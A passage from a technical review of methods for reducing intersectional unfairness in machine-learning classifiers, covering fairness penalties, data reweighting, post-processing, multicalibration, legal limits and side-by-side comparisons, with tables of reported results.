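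The target also gave the developer only limited control over the results. Lowering it from 0.223 to 0 reduced accuracy and slightly increased the ε that the penalty was supposed to shrink. On COMPAS, however, the target of 0 gave higher accuracy than 0.223 (68.6% against 68.4%) and a lower ε from decisions (0.21 against 0.67). A developer who tried only the looser target would have overestimated how much fairness reduces accuracy.

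### Penalties on statistical dependence

Another family of penalties measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's protected attributes. *MIFair* uses mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) × ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here A is the combination of protected attributes. For statistical parity, B is the prediction. For equal opportunity, B is the prediction among people whose true label is positive. Mutual information is zero only if A and B are independent, and the formula works for any number of subgroups or labels.

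Mutual information weights each subgroup by size, but large deviations count disproportionately. At the invented lender, disabled women are 1% of applicants but contribute nearly half of the mutual information, 0.0045 out of 0.0095.

One experiment trained a network to classify hair in CelebA photographs as blond, brown or black, with subgroups based on sex and whether the dataset labels the person "chubby". It is one of few experiments on a task with more than two labels. The strongest penalty reduced mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%, the largest accuracy loss at any setting. However, the dataset has hundreds of times as many women without the "chubby" label as with it, so a sizeable disparity could still remain for the smaller subgroup after a 96% reduction.

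A second experiment compared *MIFair*, on Adult with 20 subgroups defined by sex and race, with an earlier penalty based on kernel density estimation, which smooths predictions so that positive rates become differentiable. The deviation in the table is the sum of the distances between each subgroup's positive rate and the overall rate.

| Penalty, as a share of the maximum | *MIFair*: accuracy | *MIFair*: deviation | Kernel method: accuracy | Kernel method: deviation |
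|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 1.10 | 84.6% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 83.4% | 0.61 | 76.0% | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 82.7% | 0.54 | 67.6% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 78.8% | 0.19 | 60.2% | 0.08 |

*MIFair* looks much better than the kernel method in this comparison, but the kernel method is a weak baseline. A constant classifier would be about 76% accurate on Adult with no deviation, which is better than the kernel method's last two models. The strongest *MIFair* penalty in the table loses about two-thirds of the original model's accuracy advantage over the constant classifier. The moderate setting is more attractive because it removes nearly half the deviation while lowering accuracy by 1.2 points.

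Mutual information is also hard to estimate from small samples, so each training batch has to include enough people from every subgroup. *MIFair* did less well on equal opportunity than on the other criteria because only about a quarter of the people in Adult have a positive label, which leaves few non-white people with that label to learn from. The choice of criterion also matters, since gaps in true-positive rates grew when the penalty targeted equal accuracy across subgroups.

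Mutual information in this form requires distinct subgroups, so a developer must divide age into bands. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using distance covariance, which measures whether pairs of people who differ more in their protected attributes also differ more in the predictions made about them. It accepts sex as a binary value, ethnicity as a category and age as a number, and it is zero only when predictions and attributes are independent.

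Lee and colleagues applied it to COMPAS with all three attributes. The next table shows averages over ten runs on validation data. The prediction error is the ranked probability score, which for a yes-or-no label is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The divergence measures how far the subgroups' distributions of predictions are from the overall distribution, using the same formula as *MIFair*'s measure of statistical parity. The last column is the share of the variation in predictions that lies between subgroups.

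| Penalty weight λ | Prediction error | Divergence | Variation between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.2169 | 0.050 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.2193 | 0.032 | 17% |
| 40 | 0.2215 | 0.024 | 12% |
| 80 | 0.2239 | 0.021 | 9% |

Predicting the average risk for every defendant would give an error of about 0.248. With a weight of 10, the model loses about 5% of its advantage over that guess, and divergence falls by three-quarters. With a weight of 80, it loses about a quarter of its advantage, and divergence falls only a little more. The trade-off at a weight of 10 looks less favorable when fairness is measured by the variation between subgroups, which fell by only about a third.

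This table covers the version that joins all protected attributes into one list before comparing people. Lee and colleagues also tested joint distance covariance, which includes the dependence among the protected attributes. Age and ethnicity are related in COMPAS whatever the model predicts, so this penalty can never reach zero. The joint version gave lower errors than the first version at some moderate levels of divergence, but divergence began to rise again at penalty weights above 40.

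### Steering a penalty towards a target

The effect of a given weight λ depends on the dataset and penalty, so λ can't be translated directly into a legal limit or a number of people. Lee and colleagues suggest starting near the ratio of the unconstrained model's loss to its measured unfairness, then plotting loss and unfairness over a range of weights. They warn against choosing the weight by significance tests, because in a large sample even a trivial dependence is statistically significant. Choosing by fairness alone is also risky, since it may select a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction.

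Training can also adjust the penalty weight automatically. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*, set a target for unfairness and raise the weight while the model exceeds it. Their measure uses a small neural network to combine the protected attributes into the single score most strongly related to the predictions. A second version measures each attribute separately and takes the highest value. Both versions used a target of 20% of the unfairness in the original data.

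This allows a direct comparison between marginal and intersectional fairness. The table shows the average validation loss over five splits, multiplied by 100. Training without a fairness target minimises this loss, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | Attributes checked separately | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10.37 | 12.05 | 12.23 |
| COMPAS | 61.10 | 61.83 | 61.96 |
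| Law School | 14.81 | 15.89 | 15.89 |

On these datasets, the increase was noticeable, but nearly all of it was already there with separate checks for each attribute. Moving to intersectional fairness, which covers combinations of attributes, added at most 0.18, less than the typical variation between splits. Separate checks did leave more intersectional unfairness, at 34% to 38% of the original level on validation data, although the two targets are not equally strict because each is a percentage of a different measure.

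A model that meets a fairness target in training may miss it on new data. Giuliani and Lombardi also used self-adjusting penalties for differential fairness and for the size-weighted measure, again with a target of 20% of the original value. On COMPAS, differential fairness was at 20% of its original value in training but 50% on validation data, while the size-weighted measure rose only from 19% to 22%. Differential fairness depends on the most extreme subgroup rates, and COMPAS contains very few Asian or Native American defendants to learn those rates from. Training for differential fairness also did little to reduce the size-weighted measure, which remained at 82% of its original value.

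### What the developer can control

A hypothetical choice between three models shows how constraints and penalties can lead to different results.

| Model | Accuracy | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 20 points |
| B | 82.5% | 10 points |
| C | 82% | 0 points |

A developer who sets a limit of 10 points gets model B, the more accurate of the two that comply. A developer who uses a penalty can never get B. If each point of gap counts as less than 0.1 points of accuracy, A has the best total, and if it counts as more, C does. A slight change in the weight can therefore cause a large change in accuracy and fairness, and no weight gives a result in between. Using A for half the decisions and C for the other half gives an accuracy of 83% and a gap of at most 10 points, which is better than B. This is an advantage of the learner-auditor algorithm if the user can accept random decisions.

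A constraint suits a developer who has to meet a fixed limit, such as one set by a regulator. The developer learns the accuracy loss only after training, and if the limit is too strict, the only classifiers that meet it may be those that make the same prediction for everyone. A model that meets the limit on the training data can also exceed it on new people without the developer noticing. The developer can reduce that risk by setting the training limit somewhat below the required one and checking the model on separate data.

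With a penalty, the developer sets how much weight fairness gets relative to accuracy and learns the resulting levels of both only after training. Penalties work with almost any neural network, but finding a suitable weight takes many training runs. The penalty reduces a smooth measure of unfairness that may poorly reflect the model's actual decisions, as happened on the Adult dataset, so the developer should choose the weight using the gap in decisions between groups.

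Methods such as APFEx and FairRF search over several objectives and return a set of models, so the developer can compare trade-offs before choosing one. This helps when nobody has set a limit on the fairness gap or an acceptable accuracy loss in advance. But the set may include constant classifiers and may have no model near the desired gap. The developer also needs fresh data to measure the chosen model's accuracy loss and fairness gap.

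## Changing the data or the decisions instead of the training

Developers can also change the training data, or the finished model's inputs, scores or decisions, without changing the learning algorithm. These methods work with almost any kind of model, and some suit a model already in use. Changing the data can reduce accuracy because the model learns about a population that differs from the one it will be used on. Changing the decisions reduces accuracy whenever it overrides a correct prediction.

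### Reweighting and rebalancing the records

Reweighting makes some training records count more than others. As Chen and colleagues describe it, each combination of group and label gets its own weight. The weight is the share of records the combination would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share:

weight = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

In the earlier example, four equally large subgroups have base rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, which average to 35% overall. Women of race B with a positive label make up 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the records. If subgroup and label were unrelated, they would make up 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75%, so each of these records gets a weight of 8.75 / 5 = 1.75.

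| Subgroup | Base rate | Weight of a positive record | Weight of a negative record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, race A | 50% | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Men, race B | 40% | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| Women, race A | 30% | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| Women, race B | 20% | 1.75 | 0.81 |

With these weights, every subgroup has a base rate of 35%. Compared with the recorded labels, a model trained on them will tend to predict too many positives for women of race B and too few for men of race A, which lowers its accuracy. Small subgroups are also a problem because a single record can get a very large weight. If only one of 50 people in a subgroup has a positive label, that person's record gets a weight of 17.5.

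Reweighting calculates weights from the labels without considering the model's mistakes, so it can make those mistakes worse. At the invented lender, 71% of disabled women would repay, compared with 58% of all applicants, but the model refuses most of them. Reweighting would give disabled women who repay a weight of 0.81 and those who default a weight of 1.46. Training with these weights would lower the model's estimates for disabled women, which are already too low.

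Fair-SMOTE adds invented records until the subgroups are equally large and have equal shares of positive labels. It also removes ambiguous records. The lender's largest combination of subgroup and label is the 3,000 non-disabled men who repay. Only 29 disabled women default, so matching that number would take 2,971 invented records based on 29 real people. The learning algorithm would treat any quirk those 29 share as a solid pattern.

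In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Duong and Conrad (2024) remove records instead. Their program, FairDo, uses a genetic algorithm to search for the subset of the training data with the smallest gap in favourable labels. The algorithm repeatedly combines and varies candidate subsets and keeps the best ones. They tested FairDo on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 41,188 customers contacted by a Portuguese bank, and averaged the results over ten runs.

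| Dataset | Gap, attributes checked separately | Intersectional gap | Subgroups left after intersectional correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20% → 13% | 31% → 16% | 10 of 10 |
| Bank | 24% → 5% | 33% → 15% | 46.2 of 48 |
| COMPAS | 30% → 5% | 100% → 17% | 28.8 of 34 |

Duong and Conrad report that discrimination fell by 28% on average. This figure is the mean of the six reductions in percentage points, and half of the total comes from the 83-point drop on COMPAS. It also measures discrimination in the training data rather than in any model's decisions. On COMPAS, FairDo deleted every record from an average of five subgroups. A subgroup with no records cannot contribute to the gap, so the method can reach its target by deleting the subgroups it is meant to protect.

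Duong and Conrad also trained four kinds of model on the reduced data and tested them on unaltered records. AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by only 1% to 3%. A random forest on the bank data lost 2%, while its intersectional gap shrank from 38% to 15%. However, some of the original models were already weak, which limited how far their AUROC could fall. Logistic regression on Adult had an AUROC of about 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5.

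### Altering the inputs and combining predictions

MAAT trains one model for predictive performance and one fairness model for each protected attribute, using a different sample of the training data for each, and then combines their predictions. Suppose the performance model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying, while the fairness models for sex and race give 45% and 40%. The plain average is 52%, so the lender still approves the loan. Each added attribute reduces the performance model's weight in the average, and none of the fairness models accounts for combinations of attributes.

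FairMask trains extra models to estimate each protected attribute from a person's other features. When the main model makes a decision, it receives these estimates instead of the true values. It loses any information the true values would add to the prediction, but the other features can still act as proxies for them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Drives Fairness*, introduced FairHOME, which needs no extra models. It works in three steps:

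1. It copies the person's record once for every other combination of protected attributes found in the training data, leaving all other features unchanged.
2. It runs the same model on the original and all the copies.
3. It takes a majority vote, with ties going to the favourable label.

For a non-white woman, the model therefore also makes predictions for a white woman, a white man and a non-white man who are otherwise identical to her. An otherwise identical white man would get the same four predictions and the same decision, so FairHOME removes the protected attributes' direct influence on decisions. In the blue and green example, everyone gets two favourable predictions out of four, so the classifier accepts everyone and the gap disappears.

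FairHOME cannot remove differences that come through features other than the protected attributes. Lee and colleagues point out that features closely associated with a protected attribute can carry the same information. FairHOME also has no effect on a model that does not use protected attributes as inputs, because every copy of an input gets the same prediction.

Chen and colleagues tested FairHOME on six datasets, with four kinds of model on each, and repeated every experiment 20 times. The table shows the average over all 24 tasks and the results for three of them. F1 scores are macro-averaged.

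| Task | Gap in positive rates | Gap in true-positive rates | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 tasks | 19.5 → 11.6 points | 20.0 → 10.4 points | 79.4% → 79.1% | 67.5% → 66.4% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 19.6 → 10.1 | 32.2 → 6.8 | 82.1% → 81.2% | 70.9% → 68.2% |
| COMPAS, support vector machine | 49.7 → 28.7 | 35.3 → 18.5 | 67.5% → 66.1% | 66.6% → 63.2% |
| Default, random forest | 8.3 → 8.4 | 9.5 → 9.6 | 81.3% → 81.2% | 67.7% → 68.1% |

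Fairness improved in 139 of 144 combinations of task and fairness measure. The average improvement across the six measures was 47.5%, compared with 37.9% for FairMask, the best of the seven other methods tested. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points and F1 by 1.1 points, but these averages are small partly because they include tasks where almost nothing changed. On COMPAS, where the gap shrank most, the support vector machine lost 1.4 points of accuracy and 3.4 points of F1, and a gap of nearly 29 points remained.

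Some of the gap that remains after FairHOME comes from other features. When Chen and colleagues tested a variant that also altered features correlated with the protected attributes, the gap in positive rates shrank by 61% instead of 41%, but the gap in true-positive rates shrank by 41% instead of 48%. This variant beat the Fairea baseline in 80% of cases, compared with 88% for the original method.

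FairRF tries many random forests instead of correcting a single model. Each candidate has its own settings, such as the number and depth of its trees, and a percentage of training records in which to flip the protected attributes. Flipping a two-valued attribute in half the records makes it random and therefore uninformative. Flipping it in all of them would train the model to treat women as it would otherwise treat men, and vice versa. The search starts with 50 random candidates and runs for 25 generations, selecting for high accuracy and small gaps in positive rates. It takes about ten minutes and returns a set of models for the user to choose from.

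In the frontier count described earlier, d'Aloisio and colleagues compared FairRF with three versions of FairHOME on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. None of the three appeared on the frontier more often than FairRF for any pair of performance and intersectional fairness measures, but half of the fairness measures have a problem. The printed formula for average statistical parity averages the subgroups' positive rates instead of the differences between them, so a model that refuses everyone would be rated perfectly fair. If the experiments used this formula, FairRF could have appeared fairer just by accepting fewer people.

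### Changing decisions near the threshold

Setting a separate threshold for each subgroup is the simplest way to change decisions. The developer tries combinations of thresholds on labelled data held out from training and keeps the most accurate one that meets the fairness limit. The method works best when the model's scores are close to the true probabilities and every subgroup has enough people to set its threshold reliably.

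Finding the best decisions is harder when groups overlap. A developer who wants equal rates for women, disabled people and older people could set a threshold for each of the eight possible combinations, but each added group doubles the number of combinations. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm for overlapping groups and uses multicalibrated scores to guarantee the accuracy of its decisions.

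Reject-option classification changes only uncertain decisions, those with scores in a band around the threshold. Within the band, everyone from a disadvantaged group gets the favourable label and everyone from an advantaged group gets the unfavourable one. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, this amounts to a threshold of 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for the advantaged group. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 60% and 40%, these thresholds reach statistical parity with the smallest loss of accuracy. But the method sorts everyone into two categories, while four subgroups may need four thresholds. Non-white men and white women, for instance, would each have to count as either advantaged or disadvantaged.

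Equalized-odds post-processing can work with nothing but the model's yes-or-no predictions. It uses a linear program, a standard optimisation technique, to find how often to reverse each kind of prediction in each group. Suppose half the people in each of two equally large groups are truly positive, and the model has these rates:

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
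| Group 1, before | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group 2, before | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Both groups, after | 60% | 20% | 70% |

The best solution changes no decisions in group 2, so nobody in that group benefits. In group 1, it refuses a random 27% of the people the model had accepted and accepts a random 7% of those the model had refused. Overall accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. A developer who has the model's underlying scores can often lose less accuracy, because different thresholds offer more combinations of true-positive and false-positive rates.

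*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that changing the training could give higher accuracy, but changing the decisions usually brought group rates closer together. The paper attributes the closer rates to changing the decisions being a simpler optimisation problem, which a computer can solve exactly.

### The multicalibration loop

Multicalibration changes the scores before anyone sets a threshold. The original procedure, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, repeatedly looks for a subgroup whose scores are wrong and corrects them:

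1. Set aside labelled records that the model did not train on, and list the subgroups to protect, which may overlap.
2. Sort the scores into bands, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
3. For each subgroup and band, compare the average score with the share of people whose label is positive.
4. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, shift the scores of everyone in that subgroup and band by the difference. Record the correction.
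5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, because a correction can move people into another band or upset an overlapping subgroup. Stop when no difference exceeds the tolerance.
6. When a new person arrives, apply the recorded corrections in the same order.

The last step matters in practice because the original pseudocode does not produce the list of corrections needed for new cases, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes.

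The invented lender shows why the loop has to repeat. Suppose the loop first checks disabled people with a score of 0.3. This group has 450 men, 30% of whom would repay, and 90 women, 70% of whom would. Overall, 37% would repay, so the loop raises all their scores to 0.37. This is too high for the men and still far too low for the women. Two more corrections return the men to 0.3 and raise the women to 0.7.

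Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement that applies only to each subgroup's average score, not to each band. Disabled women have an average score of 0.35, but 71% would repay, so the correction adds 0.36 to all their scores. The 90 women at 0.3 move to 0.66, which is close to their true repayment rate of 70%. But the ten women at 0.8, whose scores were already correct, move to 1, the maximum.

Each correction lowers the average squared error on the records used to make it. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that each correction also makes the model more complex, so the loop is in effect further training. It can therefore overfit, learning chance patterns that do not hold for new people. In the usual guarantee for the original loop, halving the tolerance requires 16 times as many records to rule out overfitting.

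### When scores need this correction

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether ordinary models need multicalibration. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Some groups combined two attributes, such as Black women. On the tabular data alone, they ran multicalibration more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models, using both the original loop and a newer family of algorithms.

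They also tried isotonic regression, a standard method that ignores groups and corrects all scores with a single rising curve. Their main measure was the calibration error in the worst-off group, which is roughly the average gap between the group's scores and its actual share of positive labels. The table shows results for the original loop and isotonic regression on MEPS.

| Model | Worst-group error: original | Loop | Isotonic | Accuracy: original | Loop | Isotonic |
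|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 | 86.4% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 | 86.6% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 | 85.7% | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 | 71.4% | 83.5% | 83.1% |

Neural networks and logistic regression were already about as well calibrated in their worst group as any correction could make them. The loop helped support vector machines and naive Bayes, a simple method whose probabilities are often too extreme. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression gave most of that improvement.

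The loop's results are identical for all the models, which suggests that its three-point accuracy loss is misleading. Hansen and colleagues tried different splits of the data between training and correction, including one that gave all of it to correction, and reported the split with the lowest worst-group error on validation data. If that split left no data to train the original model, the loop would produce the same result for every model. Its accuracy of 83.5% is barely above the roughly 83% that a constant classifier achieves on MEPS. The loss may therefore come from discarding a good model instead of correcting it.

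The loss is clearer in a dataset of US mortgage applications. Multicalibration lowered the worst-group error of neural networks, random forests and logistic regression by 0.03 to 0.07. The neural network had its lowest worst-group error when 40% of the training data was used for the correction, but its highest accuracy when 10% was. Using 40% instead of 10% reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Reusing the training data for the correction avoids this choice, but on the Default dataset it raised the worst-group error of many corrected models by 0.05 to 0.1.

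The original loop was more useful for text and images, where it reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a model that detects cancer in images of lymph nodes, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. For a model that classifies product reviews, it fell from 0.09 to 0.05, but accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 84.8%. Isotonic regression improved four of the six models and sometimes worked better than the loop, so Hansen and colleagues recommend trying it first. They included only groups that made up more than 0.5% of the data, so the results do not show how well ordinary models are calibrated for smaller subgroups.

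Results from Meta are more favourable to multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs a list of protected features instead of a list of groups. Each round fits decision trees to the features and the previous round's scores, and this identifies the badly scored groups. The method stops when another round would increase log loss on separate data. If the first round would do so, it leaves the original model unchanged.

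Among more than 120 models at Meta, log loss improved for 88.7%, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, improved for 76.7%. These results show that correcting scores often improves predictive performance rather than reducing it. But the extra trees may have improved the models partly by learning patterns unrelated to protected groups. The figures also don't measure differences in decisions between groups.

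### Correcting one attribute after another

*A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) adjusts scores to reach statistical parity on one attribute at a time. Each step replaces a person's score with the average of the scores at the same rank in every group, weighted by group size. Suppose a woman scores 0.50, which is higher than 70% of women, and the man at the same rank among men scores 0.62. If the groups are equally large, both get 0.56. The next step does the same for race, using the adjusted scores. The software package *EquiPy* (2025) implements the method.

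Hu and colleagues tested it by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, using census records for 600,041 people in ten southern US states, with gender and race as protected attributes. F1 fell from 75.3% to 73.7% after correcting for one attribute and to 73.0% after correcting for both, so the second correction lowered F1 less than half as much as the first. Their unfairness score fell from 0.354 to 0.009. Exponentiated gradient reduction had the same F1 of 73% but left unfairness at 0.207, and it took about 355 seconds, compared with 11 for their method.

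However, their unfairness score adds up the differences for each attribute, not for combinations of attributes. Hu and colleagues argue that the steps can run in any order and give the same result as a single correction across all subgroups. The steps cannot match that correction in general if each uses only one attribute. Suppose blue men and green women have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, while everyone else has scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Men and women then have the same distribution of scores, and so do blue and green people. Both steps leave every score unchanged, and a threshold of 0.5 still accepts only blue men and green women. To reach intersectional parity, the developer has to compare ranks within each subgroup, which requires enough people in each.

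Correcting attributes one at a time can also undo earlier corrections. For example, new weights for race can upset the balance that reweighting had achieved for sex. Chen and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason to handle all attributes together. Correcting for only some attributes can also harm a subgroup. In the census data, correcting for race alone lowered the average predicted income of women outside the racial minority. Hu and colleagues kept women's average unchanged by adding a partial correction for gender.

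### What the developer needs to know and may use

The methods differ in the data they need and in whether they use a person's protected attributes when making a decision.

| Method | Data needed | Uses protected attributes when deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, Fair-SMOTE, FairDo, MAAT | Full training data, with protected attributes | Only if the model takes them as inputs |
| FairMask | Full training data, with protected attributes | Replaces them with guesses |
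| FairHOME | The possible values of each protected attribute | Tries every combination |
| Subgroup thresholds, equalized-odds post-processing | Labelled records, with protected attributes | Yes |
| Reject-option classification | Labelled records for choosing the band | Yes |
| Multicalibration | Labelled records, with protected attributes | Yes, if they define the groups |
| Hu and colleagues' method | Records with protected attributes; labels not needed for the correction | Yes |

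A company that buys a finished model may not have access to its training data, which rules out the methods in the first two rows. FairHOME would still work if the model takes protected attributes as inputs. The company would not need to know the applicant's attributes, because the vote covers every combination of them.

The law may also prevent a developer from using group membership. In the United States, section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out separate thresholds for men and women on a hiring test. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally bars lenders from asking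 about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring mortgage lending. Many lenders therefore lack the information that separate thresholds require.

Recital 67 of the European Union's AI Act calls for attention to possible biases in the datasets behind high-risk systems. Duong and Conrad note that the recital does not specify which statistical properties the data should have, and that the Act does not explicitly mention intersectional discrimination. Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, under safeguards when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not give them permission to apply different thresholds to different groups.

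Methods that use protected attributes only during training avoid the most direct conflict with these rules, but the developer still needs a lawful way to collect the attributes.

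## What side-by-side comparisons of methods have found

Researchers who propose a mitigation method usually test it themselves, on datasets and settings they choose. Comparisons that run many methods under the same conditions have produced less favourable results. Several methods widen the gaps between subgroups, so the average accuracy loss across methods is a poor guide to how much making a model fairer reduces its accuracy.

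### One protected attribute against two

In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues applied 11 mitigation methods to Adult, COMPAS, Default and two years of MEPS. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network, repeating every experiment 20 times with new random splits. They ran each method with one protected attribute and then with two together, so comparing the results shows the effect of adding the second attribute. The table gives the average loss as a percentage of the original score, with F1 macro-averaged.

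| Score | Loss with one attribute | Loss with two attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| F1 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| MCC | 2.0% | 4.3% |

Because the losses of F1 and MCC roughly doubled, Chen and colleagues advise against reporting accuracy alone. The advice is sound, but the losses are still small, and one method causes most of the increase. Prejudice remover, which penalises models whose predictions depend on protected attributes, lost 3.4% of F1 with one attribute and 10.4% with two. The average F1 loss of the other ten methods rose only from about 0.6% to 0.9%.

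The next table shows each method's results as percentage changes from the original model. A negative number is an improvement for a gap and a loss for accuracy or F1. All figures are for two attributes, except in the column for one attribute.

| Method | Gap in positive rates | Gap in true-positive rates | Accuracy | F1, one attribute | F1, two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −20.0 | −22.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
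| Disparate impact remover | −14.6 | −3.0 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Fair-SMOTE | +15.2 | −14.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| META | +236.4 | +66.0 | −9.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | −3.7 | +57.5 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Prejudice remover | −41.7 | −6.9 | −1.6 | −3.4 | −10.4 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | −20.6 | −17.2 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −2.1 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | −9.5 | −10.0 | −0.6 | −4.6 | −2.2 |
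| Reject-option classification | +80.2 | +39.8 | −6.1 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| MAAT | −29.3 | −29.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −2.9 |
| FairMask | −22.2 | −32.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

META, which builds the fairness criterion into training, more than tripled the gap in positive rates, and reject-option classification nearly doubled it. Across all 11 methods, the gap in positive rates grew by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the gap in true-positive rates shrank by 1.6 points. The methods therefore improved fairness very little, while reducing accuracy by an average of 2.4%. META, reject-option classification and Fair-SMOTE accounted for nearly four-fifths of the accuracy loss.

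Those three methods lost 5% to 9% of accuracy but gained 7% to 9% of recall, which suggests that they gave the less common label to too many people. Prejudice remover's precision rose by 4.3% and its recall fell by 8.5%, which is consistent with giving that label to fewer people. Giving the label to too many people hurts accuracy more than F1, while giving it to too few hurts F1 more.

Averaging percentage changes also gives a lot of weight to tasks where the gap was initially small. By this measure, Fair-SMOTE appears to widen the gap in positive rates by 15%, although it narrowed the gap by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

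The three most reliable methods were reweighting, MAAT and FairMask, which reduced the gap in at least 90% of the 60 combinations of dataset, model and fairness measure. They cut gaps by about 20% to 35%, or 3 to 7 percentage points, and lost at most 0.4% of accuracy and 2.9% of F1. This is good evidence that gaps can be partly reduced with little loss of performance, but most of the gap remained, so these results are weak evidence of how much performance would be lost by removing it. MAAT's strong result is also not fully independent, because the four researchers who ran the comparison had developed it. Other teams developed reweighting and FairMask, which did nearly as well.

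The comparison also does not hold fairness constant, so a method can lose little accuracy with two attributes simply because it does not enforce the stricter requirement.

### Beating a crude baseline

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with the Fairea baseline, which replaces a random selection of predictions with the most common label. On average, the methods beat the baseline in 52.4% of cases and made both fairness and performance worse in 18.4%. MAAT, FairMask and reweighting beat it in 81.2%, 80.6% and 76.9% of cases, and the weakest method beat it in 9.0%. Reweighting improved both fairness and performance in 40% of cases.

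The percentages for each method come from 6,000 cases but only 400 trained models. Each model counts 15 times, once for every pairing of three fairness measures with five performance scores. The results therefore carry less information than 6,000 independent cases would.

The methods did best on COMPAS, where the two labels are almost equally common. Chen and colleagues say this is because balanced data are easier to classify. Another likely reason is that Fairea allows a larger accuracy loss on COMPAS than on datasets such as MEPS.

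### Correcting one attribute at the expense of another

Chen and colleagues found that correcting only the attribute with the larger gap made fairness worse on the other attribute in 57.5% of scenarios, and that the harm was large and statistically significant in 29.1%. The second figure is more informative, because a method with no systematic effect on the other attribute would still make fairness on it slightly worse about half the time.

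Fair-SMOTE reduced fairness for the other attribute in 88.3% of scenarios, reject-option classification in 85.0% and META in 81.7%, compared with 22.5% for equalized-odds post-processing. Reject-option classification, for example, changes only uncertain decisions, and Chen and colleagues point out that predictions for non-white men and white women are often uncertain. When the method corrects for sex, many non-white men therefore lose a favourable decision while many white women gain one, which widens the racial gap.

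Chen and colleagues also found less harm in datasets where the privileged values of the two attributes tend to occur together, with a correlation of −0.64 across ten tasks. The evidence for this explanation is thin because the ten tasks come from only five datasets, and the two years of MEPS have almost the same relationship between sex and race but very different rates of harm, about 69% and 50%.

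### Real patients and synthetic data

In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested 12 mitigation methods, alone and in combination, with seven kinds of model. The models used records from All of Us, a US health research programme, to predict which patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, would have a stroke within two years. The researchers measured gaps across combinations of race and gender. They also generated synthetic datasets modelled on a clinical task. The table shows average changes from the original models.

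| Task | Methods used | Equalized-odds gap | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | One | +7.2 points | −0.011 | −1.5 points |
| Stroke | Several | +16.3 points | −0.048 | −2.6 points |
| Synthetic | One | −1.8 points | −0.001 | −0.4 points |
| Synthetic | Several | −3.3 points | −0.013 | −2.1 points |

On the stroke data, the equalized-odds gap shrank in only 22.3% of runs with one method and 26.2% of runs with several. Combining methods led to more than twice the average increase in the gap and more than four times the loss of AUROC than using one method. A developer who picked a combination without testing it would probably have ended up with a less fair and less accurate model.

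The synthetic tests were easier because Souligne and colleagues built each dataset around a bias that a particular method is meant to correct. For example, to test a method that invents extra records for rare groups, they made some subgroups very rare. This is a reasonable way to check that the software works, but a hospital does not know in advance which bias its records contain.

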